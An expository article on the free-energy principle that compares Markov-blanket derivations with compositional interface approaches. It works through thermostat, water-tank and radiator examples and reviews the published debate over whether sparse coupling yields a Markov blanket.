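# Explicit compositional interfaces versus Markov-blanket derivations of the free-energy principle

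## What are the two approaches, and what does each assume?

The free-energy principle is the claim that one can describe things that persist apart from their surroundings as minimising a quantity called variational free energy. This quantity comes from statistics, where it measures how well a guess about something hidden fits a model and some data. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed the principle in 2006 as a theory of the brain. He has since extended it to cells and, in its most general form, to every object that has a statistical boundary. On this view, perception and action are both forms of inference, and so, in a weak sense, is whatever a cell does to stay intact.

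Researchers use this mathematics to model agents in two ways. Friston and his co-workers use blanket derivations, which start from physics. They write down the equations of motion for a whole system, agent and world together, and try to show that any part behind a suitable boundary, called a Markov blanket, will look as if it infers and acts. Toby St Clere Smithe, who works in category theory (the branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together), starts from an interface. He first specifies which signals pass between agent and environment, then constructs the agent to fit them.

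### Agent and environment

In a room with a thermostat, the air temperature is an external state, η. The thermometer reading is a sensory state, s, which the room sets and the control circuit responds to. The position of the heater switch is an active state, a, which the circuit sets and the room responds to. The state inside the circuit is the internal state, μ. The reading and the switch position together are the blanket states, b = (s, a). The room and the circuit affect each other only through these two, and the influence runs in a loop because the heater changes the temperature that the thermometer measures. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, divides a cell the same way, with the surface of the membrane as sensory states, the actin filaments beneath it as active states, and the interior as internal states.

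The physics of the house doesn't determine which parts belong to the agent and which to the environment. An engineer can count the thermometer as part of the environment, or the boiler as part of the agent, and still calculate every temperature correctly. The two approaches differ on where this division comes from.

### Variational free energy

Suppose a room is either cold or warm, and its thermometer reads either low or high. A generative model is a joint probability distribution over the hidden state (the room's temperature) and the observation (the reading). *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) uses nearly the same example, with a temperature receptor and a source of heat. One usually writes the model as a prior multiplied by a likelihood. Let the prior probability of a cold room be 0.25, and let the thermometer read low with probability 0.9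 in a cold room and 0.1 in a warm one. Then "cold and low" has probability 0.225 and "warm and low" has probability 0.075, so a low reading has probability 0.3. The posterior is the distribution over the hidden state given the observation. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the room is cold after a low reading is 0.225 / 0.3, or 0.75.

With two hidden states there is nothing more to do. With many, the trouble is the 0.3, since the probability of the observation is a sum over every possible hidden state. de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, counts the terms for a small model with 80 parameters and ten possible values for each, and gets 10^80. Variational inference avoids the sum. One picks a trial distribution q over the hidden states and scores it by its variational free energy:

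F = KL(q || posterior) − log p(observation)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under q of log(q / posterior). It measures how far q is from the posterior, and it is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. So F can never fall below −log p(observation), called the surprisal of the observation, and equals it exactly when q is the posterior. We can compute F without knowing the posterior, because F also equals the average under q of log q(η) − log p(η, observation), which depends only on q and the generative model.

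For a low reading, with natural logarithms, the numbers are as follows.

| Trial probability that the room is cold | KL(q \|\| posterior) | −log p(low) | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (the prior, left unrevised) | 0.549 | 1.204 | 1.753 |
| 0.50 | 0.144 | 1.204 | 1.348 |
| 0.75 (the posterior) | 0 | 1.204 | 1.204 |

A better belief can only remove the KL term. The other term depends on what the thermometer reads, which action can change. If the heater comes on and the reading goes to high, the observation has probability 0.7 and the floor drops to 0.357. In the modelling framework called active inference, the agent perceives by adjusting q and acts to bring about observations that its model makes probable. For plans, it uses a related score, expected free energy, which covers future observations. One odd consequence is that the prior probability of 0.25 for a cold room is both a forecast and,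 in effect, the thermostat's set point. Da Costa and colleagues accept this openly and equate their agents' preferred sensations with those the model scores as likely.

This is a method of approximation and does not depend on physics. It works for any q and any generative model, whether or not anything in the world implements them.

### Markov blankets and interfaces

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in 1988 as a property of Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a graph whose nodes are random variables and whose arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it directly, with no path that leads back to its own start. Here is a small one:

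month → weather → room temperature → thermometer reading → switch

with one more arrow from the thermometer's battery to its reading. The Markov blanket of a node consists of its parents, its children, and the other parents of its children. For the room temperature these are the weather, the reading and the battery. The battery belongs there because a low reading from a thermometer with a failing battery is weaker evidence of a cold room. Once one knows all three values, neither the month nor the position of the switch adds any information about the temperature. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, go through the same exercise on a network of twenty variables, where the blanket of the node they choose has six members: two parents, two children and two co-parents. The practical gain is that anyone who wants to estimate that node can ignore the other thirteen.

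Pearl's blanket is therefore a property of the model. Every variable in such a network has one, the weather as well as the thermometer, and the blanket changes if the modeller draws a different graph. The graph above also leaves out the most important fact about a thermostat, that the switch heats the room. An arrow from switch to temperature would create a loop, which a Bayesian network doesn't allow, so the modeller would have to give each variable a separate node at each moment.

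In the literature on the free-energy principle the blanket has a larger task. It divides everything there is in the system into internal, external and blanket states, and requires that internal and external states be independent given the blanket:

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b)

When a Markov blanket is treated as the boundary of a thing, Bruineberg and colleagues call it a "Friston blanket" to distinguish it from Pearl's. They argue that moving from Pearl's blanket to Friston's requires premises that the mathematics does not supply. Even a thermostat could fail the conditional independence that a Markov blanket requires. If its circuit stores the last hour of readings, the circuit's state carries information about the room that the present reading and switch position lack.

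An interface specifies only the outputs that a system can show and the inputs that it can receive. The thermostat's outputs are "heater on" and "heater off", and its inputs are "low" and "high". A bimetal strip, a microchip, or a person who watches the thermometer and works the switch by hand could each implement that interface. The room has the same interface with inputs and outputs swapped, since it receives the heater's setting and returns readings. The specification contains no probabilities, so there is no independence to test. Signals that are not listed cannot pass, because the model has no channel for them. *Structured Active Inference* (Smithe, 2024) gives every agent's generative model an explicit interface of this sort and presents it as a vast generalisation of the Markov blanket. It also allows the possible inputs to vary with the current output, as what a person can see depends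 on whether their eyes are open. "Generalisation" may be the wrong word, though, because the modeller assumes an interface, whereas a claim that a given probability distribution has a certain blanket can be wrong.

### Assuming an agent and deriving one

People use the name "free-energy principle" for two different activities. In the first, a modeller writes down a generative model, assumes that an agent such as a rat or a robot minimises free energy under it, and works out what the agent would do. If the prediction is bad, the modeller changes the model. This approach doesn't address whether nature must contain such agents. In the second, a theorist starts from a stochastic process, a set of quantities that change over time partly at random, without assuming any agent. The theorist then tries to prove that, under certain conditions, some part of the process will look like an agent that minimises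 free energy.

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found errors in Markov-blanket derivations and gave a counterexample to the central lemma of Friston's 2013 argument. They leave open whether the derivations can be repaired, but write that the technical issues do not affect approaches that assume a free-energy-minimising agent from the start. The interface approach is one of these, so it avoids the problems, but only because it does not try to show where agents come from.

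The derivations also have premises, which often include the blanket itself. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, note that the theory takes it as an axiom that the system has a steady-state density, a probability distribution over its states that no longer changes with time. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, their reply to an early version of the critique, say that a thing "is defined stipulatively in terms of a Markov blanket". According to Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, most of the literature specifies in advance both that a blanket exists and where it lies. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026), which tests the blanket condition on simulated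 chemical spots that grow and divide, treats it as necessary but not sufficient for the inferential reading, which also requires a smooth map relating the expected internal state to the expected external state, given the blanket.

Both approaches may stipulate a boundary, but they try to get different things from it. Friston tries to derive inference itself, or at least the appearance of it, from the blanket, the steady state and some further conditions. Smithe stipulates the generative model along with the interface, and uses them to describe how agents combine, nest inside one another and change their connections. De Vries draws another division, between a "high road" to active inference, which starts from physics, and a "low road", which starts from the theory of inference. His division doesn't match this one, because his low road includes a derivation by Beck and Ramstead that drops Friston's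 physical postulates but still relies on a Markov blanket.

### How the two programmes developed

Friston has moved from assuming that a system models its environment to deriving it. Friston, Kilner and Harrison (2006), in *A free energy principle for the brain*, assumed that a system's state and structure encode a probabilistic model of its environment, and asked how a brain would then behave. Millidge and colleagues describe the case for the principle up to about 2010 as heuristic. The argument was that an organism has to keep its states within bounds, and so must keep surprisal low on average. It cannot evaluate surprisal directly, but it can evaluate free energy, which is never smaller than surprisal.

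Earlier versions held that living things must minimise free energy because otherwise they could not exist. In 2013 Friston conceded that this was somewhat tautological and reversed the argument, claiming that any system that exists will appear to minimise free energy, provided that it has a Markov blanket and its long-run averages converge. He also argued that blankets are almost inevitable wherever forces act only over short distances. On this stronger claim, the boundary would be a result rather than a premise. By his account, a cell membrane forms a blanket but a candle flame cannot have one. Beck and Ramstead disagree about the flame because they allow blankets to move. Friston's 2019 monograph, *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, extended the theory to every "thing" statistically distinguishable from other things, from quantum systems to classical bodies. The 2020 reply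 acknowledges at least one technical error in the monograph.

The compositional programme began with a theorem about Bayes' rule. Smithe proved in *Bayesian Updates Compose Optically* (2020) that when one random process feeds into another, inverting the parts in reverse order gives the same belief as inverting the whole at once, up to differences of probability zero. In his example, a cinema viewer infers the picture on one patch of the screen from the light on the retina, then infers the state of the whole screen from that patch. Smithe extended the work to active inference in *Compositional Active Inference I* (2021), *Compositional Active Inference II* (2022) and a longer thesis, *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2022). The 2024 paper on structured active inference is an extended abstract that announces work in progress.

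In *Polynomial Life* (2022), Smithe traces his programme to a 2020 conference submission and to a concern with what gives physical systems life. His construction in *Compositional Active Inference II* goes only from statistical models to dynamical systems that carry them out. He remarks there that the free-energy principle suggests maps the other way, from a dynamical system to a model that it can be said to embody. He hypothesizes that the two directions might match in a precise mathematical sense.

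That leaves two questions. The first is whether the blanket derivation succeeds, given its premises, the criticisms of it, and the replies to those criticisms. The second is whether a declared interface, if it avoids the criticisms, does so through better mathematics or because explaining where agents come from is no longer a goal.

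## How does the free-energy principle try to derive an agent from physics?

The Markov-blanket derivation starts from a system with no agent in it, only quantities that influence each other and are subject to noise. After six steps, some of those quantities look as if they perceive and act. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, compare the result to the principle of least action in mechanics, which describes the path of any ball in flight without explaining how to throw it.

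A tank of water in a room is enough to follow most of the steps. Let η be the temperature of the air, b that of the glass and μ that of the water, each in degrees above its usual value. Heat passes between the air and the glass, and between the glass and the water. The air and the water also drift back towards their usual temperatures, and random disturbances act on all three:

dη/dt = −η + ½b + noise

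db/dt = −b + ½η + ½μ + noise

dμ/dt = −μ + ½b + noise

The numbers come from an example in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021), with some signs changed so that the three temperatures tend to rise and fall together. Few people would call the tank an agent, so it is a good check on how much each step assumes.

### Step 1: noisy motion with a steady state

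Collect all the states of a system, agent and world together, in one vector x. The first assumption is that x obeys a Langevin equation:

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

The flow f(x) is the average motion from each state, and ω is Gaussian noise with covariance 2Γ. Da Costa's doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2023), starts from this equation because a theory of living things has to agree with the rest of physics, and statistical mechanics rests on equations of this form. The equation is already an approximation, because it assumes the fluctuations are so much faster than the states that any correlation between the noise at one moment and the next can be ignored.

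Nobody can predict a single run of the tank, but the probability density over its states changes in a deterministic way. It follows the Fokker–Planck equation, in which ∇ stands for the slope in each direction:

∂p/∂t = ∇ · (Γ∇p − f p)

Noise spreads the density out (the first term) and the flow carries it along (the second). When the two balance everywhere, p stops changing and is a steady-state density. The tank has one. It is Gaussian, and its surprisal ℑ = −log p, leaving out a constant, is

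ℑ(η, b, μ) = η² + b² + μ² − ηb − bμ

The steady state matters because Friston and colleagues define a thing by conditional independence, which is a property of a probability density. If the density keeps changing, a thing defined this way might exist only for an instant. They conclude that the definition needs a density that does not change over time, which could be a steady-state density over states or a density over whole paths.

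### Step 2: splitting the flow

If the system has a steady-state density, one can write its flow in terms of that density:

f = Q∇ℑ − Γ∇ℑ − Λ

The term −Γ∇ℑ moves the system down the slope of surprisal, towards more likely states. The solenoidal flow, Q∇ℑ, runs at right angles to the slope and leaves ℑ unchanged, because Q is an antisymmetric matrix (swapping its rows and columns flips the sign of every entry). Λ is a correction that is zero when Q is the same everywhere. In 2013, Friston compared the combined motion to walking up a winding mountain path.

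With two variables and a standard Gaussian density, the solenoidal part is a rotation about the origin. Its speed can change, even to zero, without altering the density, so the steady state alone doesn't determine how a system moves. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Kringelbach and colleagues (2025), in *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics*, use this circulation to distinguish two kinds of steady state. At equilibrium there is no net current of probability, and a film of the system looks the same on average when played backwards. Out of equilibrium there is a net current, which changes direction when the film is played backwards. The studies they review find that brain activity is less reversible during cognitive tasks than at rest.

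Da Costa and colleagues prove the splitting by running the process backwards. At steady state, the reversed process is also a diffusion, with its own flow. Half the sum of the two flows is the same in both directions of time, and it equals −Γ∇ℑ when Γ is constant. Half the difference changes sign when time is reversed. It moves probability around without changing the density anywhere, and by a standard result, any smooth flow of this kind can be written using an antisymmetric matrix, from which Q follows. Conversely, any flow of this form leaves p steady.

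The theorem therefore holds for both brains and water tanks. In the tank, Q is zero and Γ is ½, so the water's flow is −½(2μ − b), which equals the −μ + ½b in its equation of motion. This movement towards more likely temperatures balances the spreading effect of the noise.

### Step 3: dividing the states

Next comes the boundary. The derivation divides x into external, sensory, active and internal states and restricts which of them may influence which:

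dη/dt = f_η(η, s, a) + ω_η

ds/dt = f_s(η, s, a) + ω_s

da/dt = f_a(s, a, μ) + ω_a

dμ/dt = f_μ(s, a, μ) + ω_μ

Sparse coupling means that external states do not appear in the equations of motion for active and internal states, and internal states do not appear in those for external and sensory states. The derivation also needs the steady-state density to factorise given the blanket, which is a condition on the statistical dependence between states rather than on their direct influence on each other.

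In the tank, the two agree. The temperatures of the air and the water have a correlation of one third because both exchange heat with the glass. Given the temperature of the glass, their correlation is zero. This follows from the surprisal, which has no term that multiplies η by μ. For any Gaussian density, η and μ are conditionally independent exactly when that term is absent. Da Costa and colleagues state this condition as a zero in the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix.

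Solenoidal flow can break the match between sparse coupling and the blanket condition. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* relates the two by differentiating the flow, which gives J = (Q − Γ)H. J records how each state's flow depends on the other states, and H, the matrix of second derivatives of surprisal, records conditional dependence. If Q is zero and the noise sources are independent, J and H have zeros in the same places. A nonzero Q mixes the rows of H, so a zero in one matrix need not be a zero in the other. The 2020 reply therefore rules out solenoidal coupling between the pair (η, s) and the pair (a, μ). Beyond the independence in the blanket condition, it also assumes that active states are independent of external states, and sensory states of internal states, each given the rest. Under these assumptions, sparse coupling and the blanket both hold. Whether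 sparse coupling implies a blanket without them is disputed.

### Step 4: removing the external states from the surprisal

The literature calls internal and active states together the autonomous states, α = (a, μ). Steps 2 and 3 give their flow as

f_α = (Q_αα − Γ_αα) ∇_α ℑ(η, s, a, μ)

This equation is odd because its left side doesn't depend on the external states, but its right side is the slope of a function that includes them. Friston noticed this in 2013 and resolved it by averaging over the external states.

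Hold s, a and μ fixed and average both sides over η, using the conditional density p(η | s, a, μ). The left side stays as it was, since η isn't in it. On the right, split log p(η, s, a, μ) into log p(s, a, μ) + log p(η | s, a, μ). The average slope of the second part is the slope of the integral of p(η | s, a, μ), and that integral is always 1, so the slope is zero. What remains is

f_α = (Q_αα − Γ_αα) ∇_α ℑ(s, a, μ)

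where ℑ(s, a, μ) is the surprisal of the agent's own states, boundary included. This is the marginal flow lemma. For the tank, −log p(b, μ) is ¾b² − bμ + μ², up to a constant. Its slope in μ is 2μ − b, the same as before, though the air has dropped out of the formula.

### Step 5: from surprisal to free energy

So far nothing in the system is a belief. Step 5 introduces one by assigning to each internal state μ a density q_μ(η) over external states. The variational free energy is then

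F(b, μ) = KL(q_μ(η) || p(η | b)) − log p(b, μ)

Here the steady-state density serves as the generative model, whereas in the thermostat calculation a modeller wrote that model down. The surprisal also covers the internal states, rather than only the thermometer reading as before.

Which density should go with which internal state? Da Costa and colleagues answer with a synchronisation map. For each blanket state b there is an expected internal state, E[μ | b], and an expected external state, E[η | b]. The map σ takes one to the other:

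σ(E[μ | b]) = E[η | b]

They then let q_μ be a Gaussian centred on σ(μ), with the same covariance as the true posterior. The divergence is zero exactly when μ is at its expected value given the blanket.

If the glass is 2 degrees above its usual temperature, the expected temperatures of the water and the air are each 1 degree above their own usual values, so the map is σ(μ) = μ. When the water is at 0, its "belief" about the air is centred on 0, which is one degree too low. The KL term is then 1 and F is 4, leaving out constants. When the water reaches 1, the KL term is 0 and F falls to 2, its minimum for that glass temperature. On average the water moves towards 1, since with b = 2 its flow is 1 − μ. Surprisal has the same minimum, but its slope in μ is half that of F, so descending either one moves μ in the same direction but at a different speed.

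A synchronisation map exists if and only if any two blanket states that give the same expected internal state also give the same expected external state. If the internal states have at least as many dimensions as the blanket, and the couplings between them are drawn at random, this condition holds with probability 1. It fails for double glazing, where the blanket consists of two panes, with the air touching only the outer one and the water only the inner. Warming the outer pane while holding the inner one fixed raises the expected temperature of the air but doesn't change that of the water, so the air's expected temperature can't be a function of the water's.

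The extra independences that the 2020 reply adds in step 3 follow the same pattern, with the sensory states on the external side of the blanket and the active states on the internal side. In the linear Gaussian case, this pattern rules out a synchronisation map defined over the whole blanket, unless the expected external state doesn't depend on the blanket.

Da Costa and colleagues checked the map numerically. They drew a million samples from a Gaussian density with a blanket, sorted them by blanket state and averaged the internal and external states in each group. The averaged internal states predicted the averaged external ones through σ when the condition held, but not when it failed. For non-Gaussian densities, they propose fitting a Gaussian around a peak, which makes the inference approximate.

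### Step 6: perception and action

The last step is to interpret the equations psychologically. Internal states that lower F bring q_μ closer to the posterior, which counts as perception. Active states that lower F keep the agent's own states probable, which counts as action. The steady-state density now also serves as the agent's goal, much as the thermostat's prior also served as its set point.

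Da Costa and colleagues compare this with control engineering. In their Gaussian setting, where the usual value of every variable is zero, the expected active and internal states minimise a weighted sum of squares and products of s, a and μ. An engineer would call this keeping a system near a set point, and a biologist would call it homeostasis. The weights come from the steady-state density, so the state the system usually occupies counts as its preferred state. They get something like PID control by replacing the sensory state with its integral, current value and rate of change. They say that more than 90 per cent of engineered controllers use PID or its simpler form without the rate of change.

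They also simulated a system with two external, one sensory, one active and two internal variables, started from an improbable sensory state. The active variable seemed to compensate for the sensory one, rising as the sensory variable fell, with a short delay like a reaction time. Solenoidal flow produced this pattern. Free energy, averaged over many runs, fell overall but not at every moment.

### Three versions of the argument

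The six steps have kept roughly this order since 2013, but the premises and the object said to perform inference have changed.

| Version | What it assumes | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Friston, 2013 | Long-run averages converge; there is a Markov blanket; no solenoidal coupling between the different kinds of state | Internal and active states appear to minimise free energy, and internal states encode the posterior over external states |
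| Steady-state version, 2019–2021 | A steady-state density; a Markov blanket in that density; for the explicit construction, a synchronisation map | The expected internal state, given the blanket, encodes the posterior; expected active states minimise the same free energy |
| Path version, from 2022 | Sparse coupling; a path-wise blanket | The most likely paths of internal and active states minimise free energy |

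In 2013 Friston called his proof heuristic and added a simulation, a "primordial soup" of 128 particles. Each particle affected only its near neighbours and had a position and an internal chemistry governed by the Lorenz equations, a standard source of chaotic motion. He took the eight most tightly interconnected particles as internal. Their blanket consisted of the particles that had interacted with them in the last 256 seconds of a 2,048-second run, plus others linked to them through a shared neighbour. He tried to predict the movements of the 82 external particles from the chemistry of the internal ones. For five of them, the prediction was better than the best result in a control where he reversed the external movements in time (p = 0.00052). When he stopped the active, sensory or internal particles from influencing their neighbours' chemistry, the cluster fell apart.

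The prediction test shows that internal and external states are correlated. It doesn't show that the correlation disappears once the blanket's state is known, because Friston identified the blanket from the pattern of interactions, not from the probability density.

Da Costa writes that when he began working on the principle as a master's student with Friston, he saw it as a physicist's intuition without rigorous foundations, and that his doctorate aimed to supply them. The steady-state version is more careful. It no longer requires long-run averages to converge, and it allows for processes with no noise. It also attributes inference to the expected internal state rather than the internal state at any given moment. *Some interesting observations* compares this with the way neuroscientists average many responses to the same stimulus, since any single response is too noisy to show the pattern.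 In the tank, the average water temperature for a given glass temperature "infers" the air temperature.

In this version, Da Costa and colleagues assume a density that has a Markov blanket and work out what follows. They point out that internal and external states can still influence each other directly under such a density, and give a three-variable example in which they do.

The path version defines the boundary using the density over whole paths instead of the density over states at one moment. Friston and colleagues measure the improbability of a path, given its starting point, by its action. Apart from a constant and a correction term, the action is the squared gap between the path's motion and the flow, scaled by the noise and accumulated along the path. The most likely path has no gap, so dx/dt = f(x) throughout.

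Under sparse coupling, with independent noise on each group of states, the action is a sum of four terms. The terms for η and s involve only external and blanket states, and those for a and μ involve only internal and blanket states. So given the starting states and the whole history of the blanket, the external and internal histories are independent, as a path-wise blanket requires. This argument depends on the division into sensory and active states. The tank lacks that division, because its glass responds to both the air and the water, and it has no path-wise blanket. The air and water are independent given the glass's present temperature, but not given its history. For example, if the glass has been warming quickly while the air was cool, the water was probably warm.

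Da Costa wrote in 2023 that it had become clear since the 2021 paper that the proper boundary is the path-wise one. To recover a blanket over states, he relies on what he calls the sparse coupling conjecture, which says that a path-wise blanket implies a blanket over states in sufficiently high-dimensional, nonlinear systems. He also claims that if the noise is correlated over time, internal dynamics correspond to a general form of Bayesian filtering, the running estimation of a hidden quantity from a stream of data. He further claims that if the agent is large enough for its own noise to be negligible, its most likely path minimises expected free energy, the quantity active inference uses to score plans.

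### How recent papers state the assumptions

Two recent expositions still use the steady state, although the path version is several years old. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues assume Langevin dynamics, a nonequilibrium steady state and a Markov blanket, and conclude that the most likely internal and active states descend the free energy. De Vries, writing for engineers in 2026, lists the same three assumptions, labelled F1 to F3. He takes the blanket to ensure that internal and external states are not directly coupled, but the three-variable example of Da Costa and colleagues contradicts this.

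In *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, Kearney (2026) uses maximum caliber, the rule of choosing the distribution over paths that has the greatest entropy among those that fit some constraints. Kearney describes active inference as the mathematical dual of constrained entropy maximisation for Langevin dynamics.

De Vries also distinguishes the physics from its interpretation. He calls the result of step 4, the flow of autonomous states on surprisal, the principle's core mathematical result. Assigning a belief q_μ to each internal state is an interpretive step "not forced by the dynamics themselves", and several assignments are possible. For an artificial agent, he says, the engineer chooses one.

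## Does sparse coupling produce a Markov blanket?

Sparse coupling does not, in general, produce a Markov blanket. Biehl and colleagues proved this in 2021, and Friston, Da Costa and Parr accepted it in their reply. Since then, researchers have debated how often sparsely coupled systems have a blanket anyway, and whether a blanket defined over histories could be used instead.

### Influence and independence

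Step 3 of the derivation required sparse coupling, which concerns influence, and the blanket condition, which concerns information in the steady state. For a linear system with Gaussian noise, sparse coupling puts zeros in J, the matrix of influences, and the blanket condition puts a zero between η and μ in H, the inverse of the covariance matrix. Friston presented sparse coupling as the formal expression of the blanket in his 2013 paper, and claimed in his 2019 monograph that it implies the blanket condition.

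Biehl and colleagues showed with two counterexamples that sparse coupling and a Markov blanket do not imply each other. Both examples have one external variable (η), one sensory (s), one active (a) and one internal (μ), which decay at rate 1 and receive independent noise of equal strength. In the first, every influence that sparse coupling allows has strength −2/3. Given s and a, η and μ still have a correlation of about 0.15, so there is no blanket. In the second, the allowed influences have strength −1/2, and η and μ also act on each other directly with strength of about −0.08. Biehl and colleagues found this value by solving a fifth-degree equation so that all the effects cancel in the steady state, which leaves a blanket between η and μ.

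### Two small systems

Three variables are enough to see what goes wrong. In the water tank from the last section, temperatures decay at rate 1, and the glass, b, exchanges influence of strength 0.5 with the air, η, and the water, μ. Let the noise matrix Γ now be the identity, which is twice its earlier value and changes none of the correlations. The tank has no solenoidal flow, so H is simply −J:

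| H | η | b | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| η | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| b | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| μ | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |

The zero between η and μ makes b an exact blanket.

Now let b be the temperature of a radiator that heats two rooms, whose temperatures are η and μ. A distant boiler makes the radiator's temperature fluctuate, and nothing that happens in the rooms affects it:

dη/dt = −η + b + noise

db/dt = −b + noise

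dμ/dt = −μ + b + noise

Neither room influences the other. In the steady state, each variance and covariance must lose as much per unit of time as it gains, which gives their values one by one:

- The variance of b loses twice itself and gains 2 from the noise, so it is 1.
- The covariance of b with either room loses twice itself and gains the variance of b, so it is 1/2.
- The variance of either room loses twice itself and gains 2 from the noise and 1 from the radiator, so it is 3/2.
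- The covariance of the two rooms loses twice itself and gains 1/2 through each room, so it is 1/2.

Conditioning on b subtracts (1/2 × 1/2) / 1 = 1/4 from the covariance of η and μ and from each of their variances. This leaves a covariance of 1/4 and variances of 5/4, so the partial correlation, the correlation that remains given b, is (1/4) / (5/4) = 0.2.

The rooms stay correlated because they respond to the radiator's past, and its present temperature is an imperfect record of that past. Each room's temperature is the sum of its own accumulated noise and a quantity A, which is the same for both rooms. A is a weighted average of the radiator's earlier temperatures, with weight e^(−u) on the temperature u units of time ago. The variance of A is 1/2. Knowing b removes half of it, and the remaining 1/4 equals the covariance calculated above. Suppose the radiator is now at its usual temperature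 but was hot until a few minutes ago. Both rooms will still be warm, so finding one warm is a reason to expect the other to be warm too.

These two systems also show that neither sparse coupling nor a Markov blanket implies the other. The radiator satisfies sparse coupling, with b as a sensory state, but has no blanket. The tank has a blanket but does not fully satisfy sparse coupling, because its glass is neither a sensory nor an active state.

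### How common are blankets in small systems?

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how often linear systems with weak couplings have a blanket. They wrote J as −I + C, where C holds the couplings between variables, and expanded H in powers of C. With noise of equal strength on every variable, and leaving out a constant factor, the expansion is

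H = I − ½(C + Cᵀ) + ¼(CᵀC − CCᵀ) + smaller terms

If η and μ do not influence each other directly, the first two terms contribute nothing to the entry between them, so sparse coupling gives a blanket at first order. The second-order contributions are CᵀC, which measures common effects (variables that both η and μ influence), and CCᵀ, which measures common causes (variables that influence both η and μ). In the tank, the glass is both a common effect and a common cause with the same strengths, so the two contributions cancel. The radiator is only a common cause. The formula gives −1/4 for its entry in H, but the exact value is −1/6. They differ because the formula assumes weak influences, and an influence of strength 1 is not weak.

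Sparse coupling rules out common effects in the blanket, since sensory states do not respond to μ and active states do not respond to η. Only the common causes are left:

H_ημ = −¼(C_ηs C_μsᵀ + C_ηa C_μaᵀ) + smaller terms

The derivation requires a division into sensory and active states, but this division removes the contribution that preserved the Markov blanket in the tank example. In a thermostat whose circuit monitors its own switch, the switch position is a common cause because it affects both the room and the circuit. The blanket then fails unless the effects of several common causes happen to cancel.

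Aguilera and colleagues identify two wirings that avoid the problem at second order. One is a ring in which influence runs from external to sensory to internal to active states and back to external states, as in a simple thermostat. No blanket variable in the ring influences both η and μ, so there is no common cause. The blanket is exact when there is one variable of each kind and the four influences are equally strong, but with unequal strengths it generally fails once the couplings are no longer weak.

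The other wiring is a blanket with two layers, in which sensory states exchange influence only with external and active states, and active states only with sensory and internal states. If every influence is symmetric, this blanket is exact however strong the coupling is. Symmetry is a demanding condition for an organism, because it would require, for example, that light affect the retina exactly as much as the retina affects the light.

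Aguilera and colleagues conclude that the blanket condition, along with the derivation's restrictions on solenoidal flow, holds only in "a very narrow space of parameters". They accept that a blanket can be a good approximation when couplings are very weak, but this may be less reassuring than it sounds. If the radiator's influence falls from 1 to 0.1, the partial correlation between the rooms falls from 0.2 to about 0.0025. It is this small mainly because the rooms are nearly independent even without knowing b. Their ordinary correlation also falls, to about 0.005, and knowing b removes only about half of it.

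Linear systems are a narrow test, and Friston objected that they describe living things poorly. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) therefore tried two nonlinear systems in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*. They first explain why blankets are easy to find at equilibrium, where the steady-state density is proportional to exp(−βE), with E the energy and β the inverse temperature. If η and μ interact only through b, and all interactions are between pairs of variables, the energy is the sum of a function of η and b and a function of b and μ. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the density factorises given b, which is why the tank has a blanket. Out of equilibrium, the steady-state density need not factorise in this way.

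The 2022 paper first tested two Lorenz systems, each with three chaotic variables, coupled through one variable from each. These two variables formed the proposed blanket. The paper used ten million simulated trajectories to estimate how much information the remaining variables of one system carried about those of the other, given the blanket. The estimate was close to zero without the coupling but clearly higher with it, so there was no blanket in the coupled system. Friston and co-workers had reported a blanket in the same coupled system in 2021, but only after replacing its probability density with a Gaussian approximation. The 2022 paper notes that they never claimed one for the true density.

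The second test used a network of six two-state units, small enough to calculate the probabilities exactly. The blanket was perfect with symmetric connections but failed with asymmetric ones, which were drawn at random 10,000 times for each setting. The failure tended to be worse the further the system was from equilibrium, as measured by its entropy production. Living things are far from equilibrium, so this result counts against the blanket derivation. Both test systems have only six variables, and larger ones might behave differently, though Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues call that possibility "a speculation".

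### Do large systems do better?

*Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, the reply to Biehl and colleagues, accepts that sparse coupling and a Markov blanket do not imply each other, and restricts the principle to systems that have both. It adds that fine-tuning the flow can create a blanket without sparse coupling, but that the principle does not cover such systems. This makes the derivation consistent, but the claim is narrower than Friston's in 2013. A theorist now has to show that a system has a blanket before applying the principle to it.

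Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, worked out exactly when sparse coupling is enough. Conor Heins is also one of the authors of the paper on the Lorenz systems. They assume a Gaussian steady state, and in the simplest case the solenoidal matrix Q is constant. If μ does not directly influence η, the two are independent given the remaining states exactly when

Σ Q_ηi H_iμ = 0

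where the sum runs over every variable i except η. Each term multiplies the solenoidal coupling between η and i by the statistical dependence between i and μ. In the tank, Q is zero, so the sum is zero too. In the radiator system the only nonzero term comes from b. It is ½ × (−⅓), or −1/6, and there is nothing to cancel it.

Heins and Da Costa generally agree with the critics that influence and independence have no simple relationship, but they are optimistic about large systems. If each variable interacts only with a few neighbours, most entries of Q and H are zero, so most of the products are too. As the number of variables grows, the chance that the whole sum vanishes approaches 1. They note that this depends on assumptions about real systems. If Q varies with the state, the argument also requires the solenoidal coupling between two variables to depend only on those two. Researchers can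 test whether these assumptions hold in simulated systems with local interactions, such as the chemical spots mentioned earlier.

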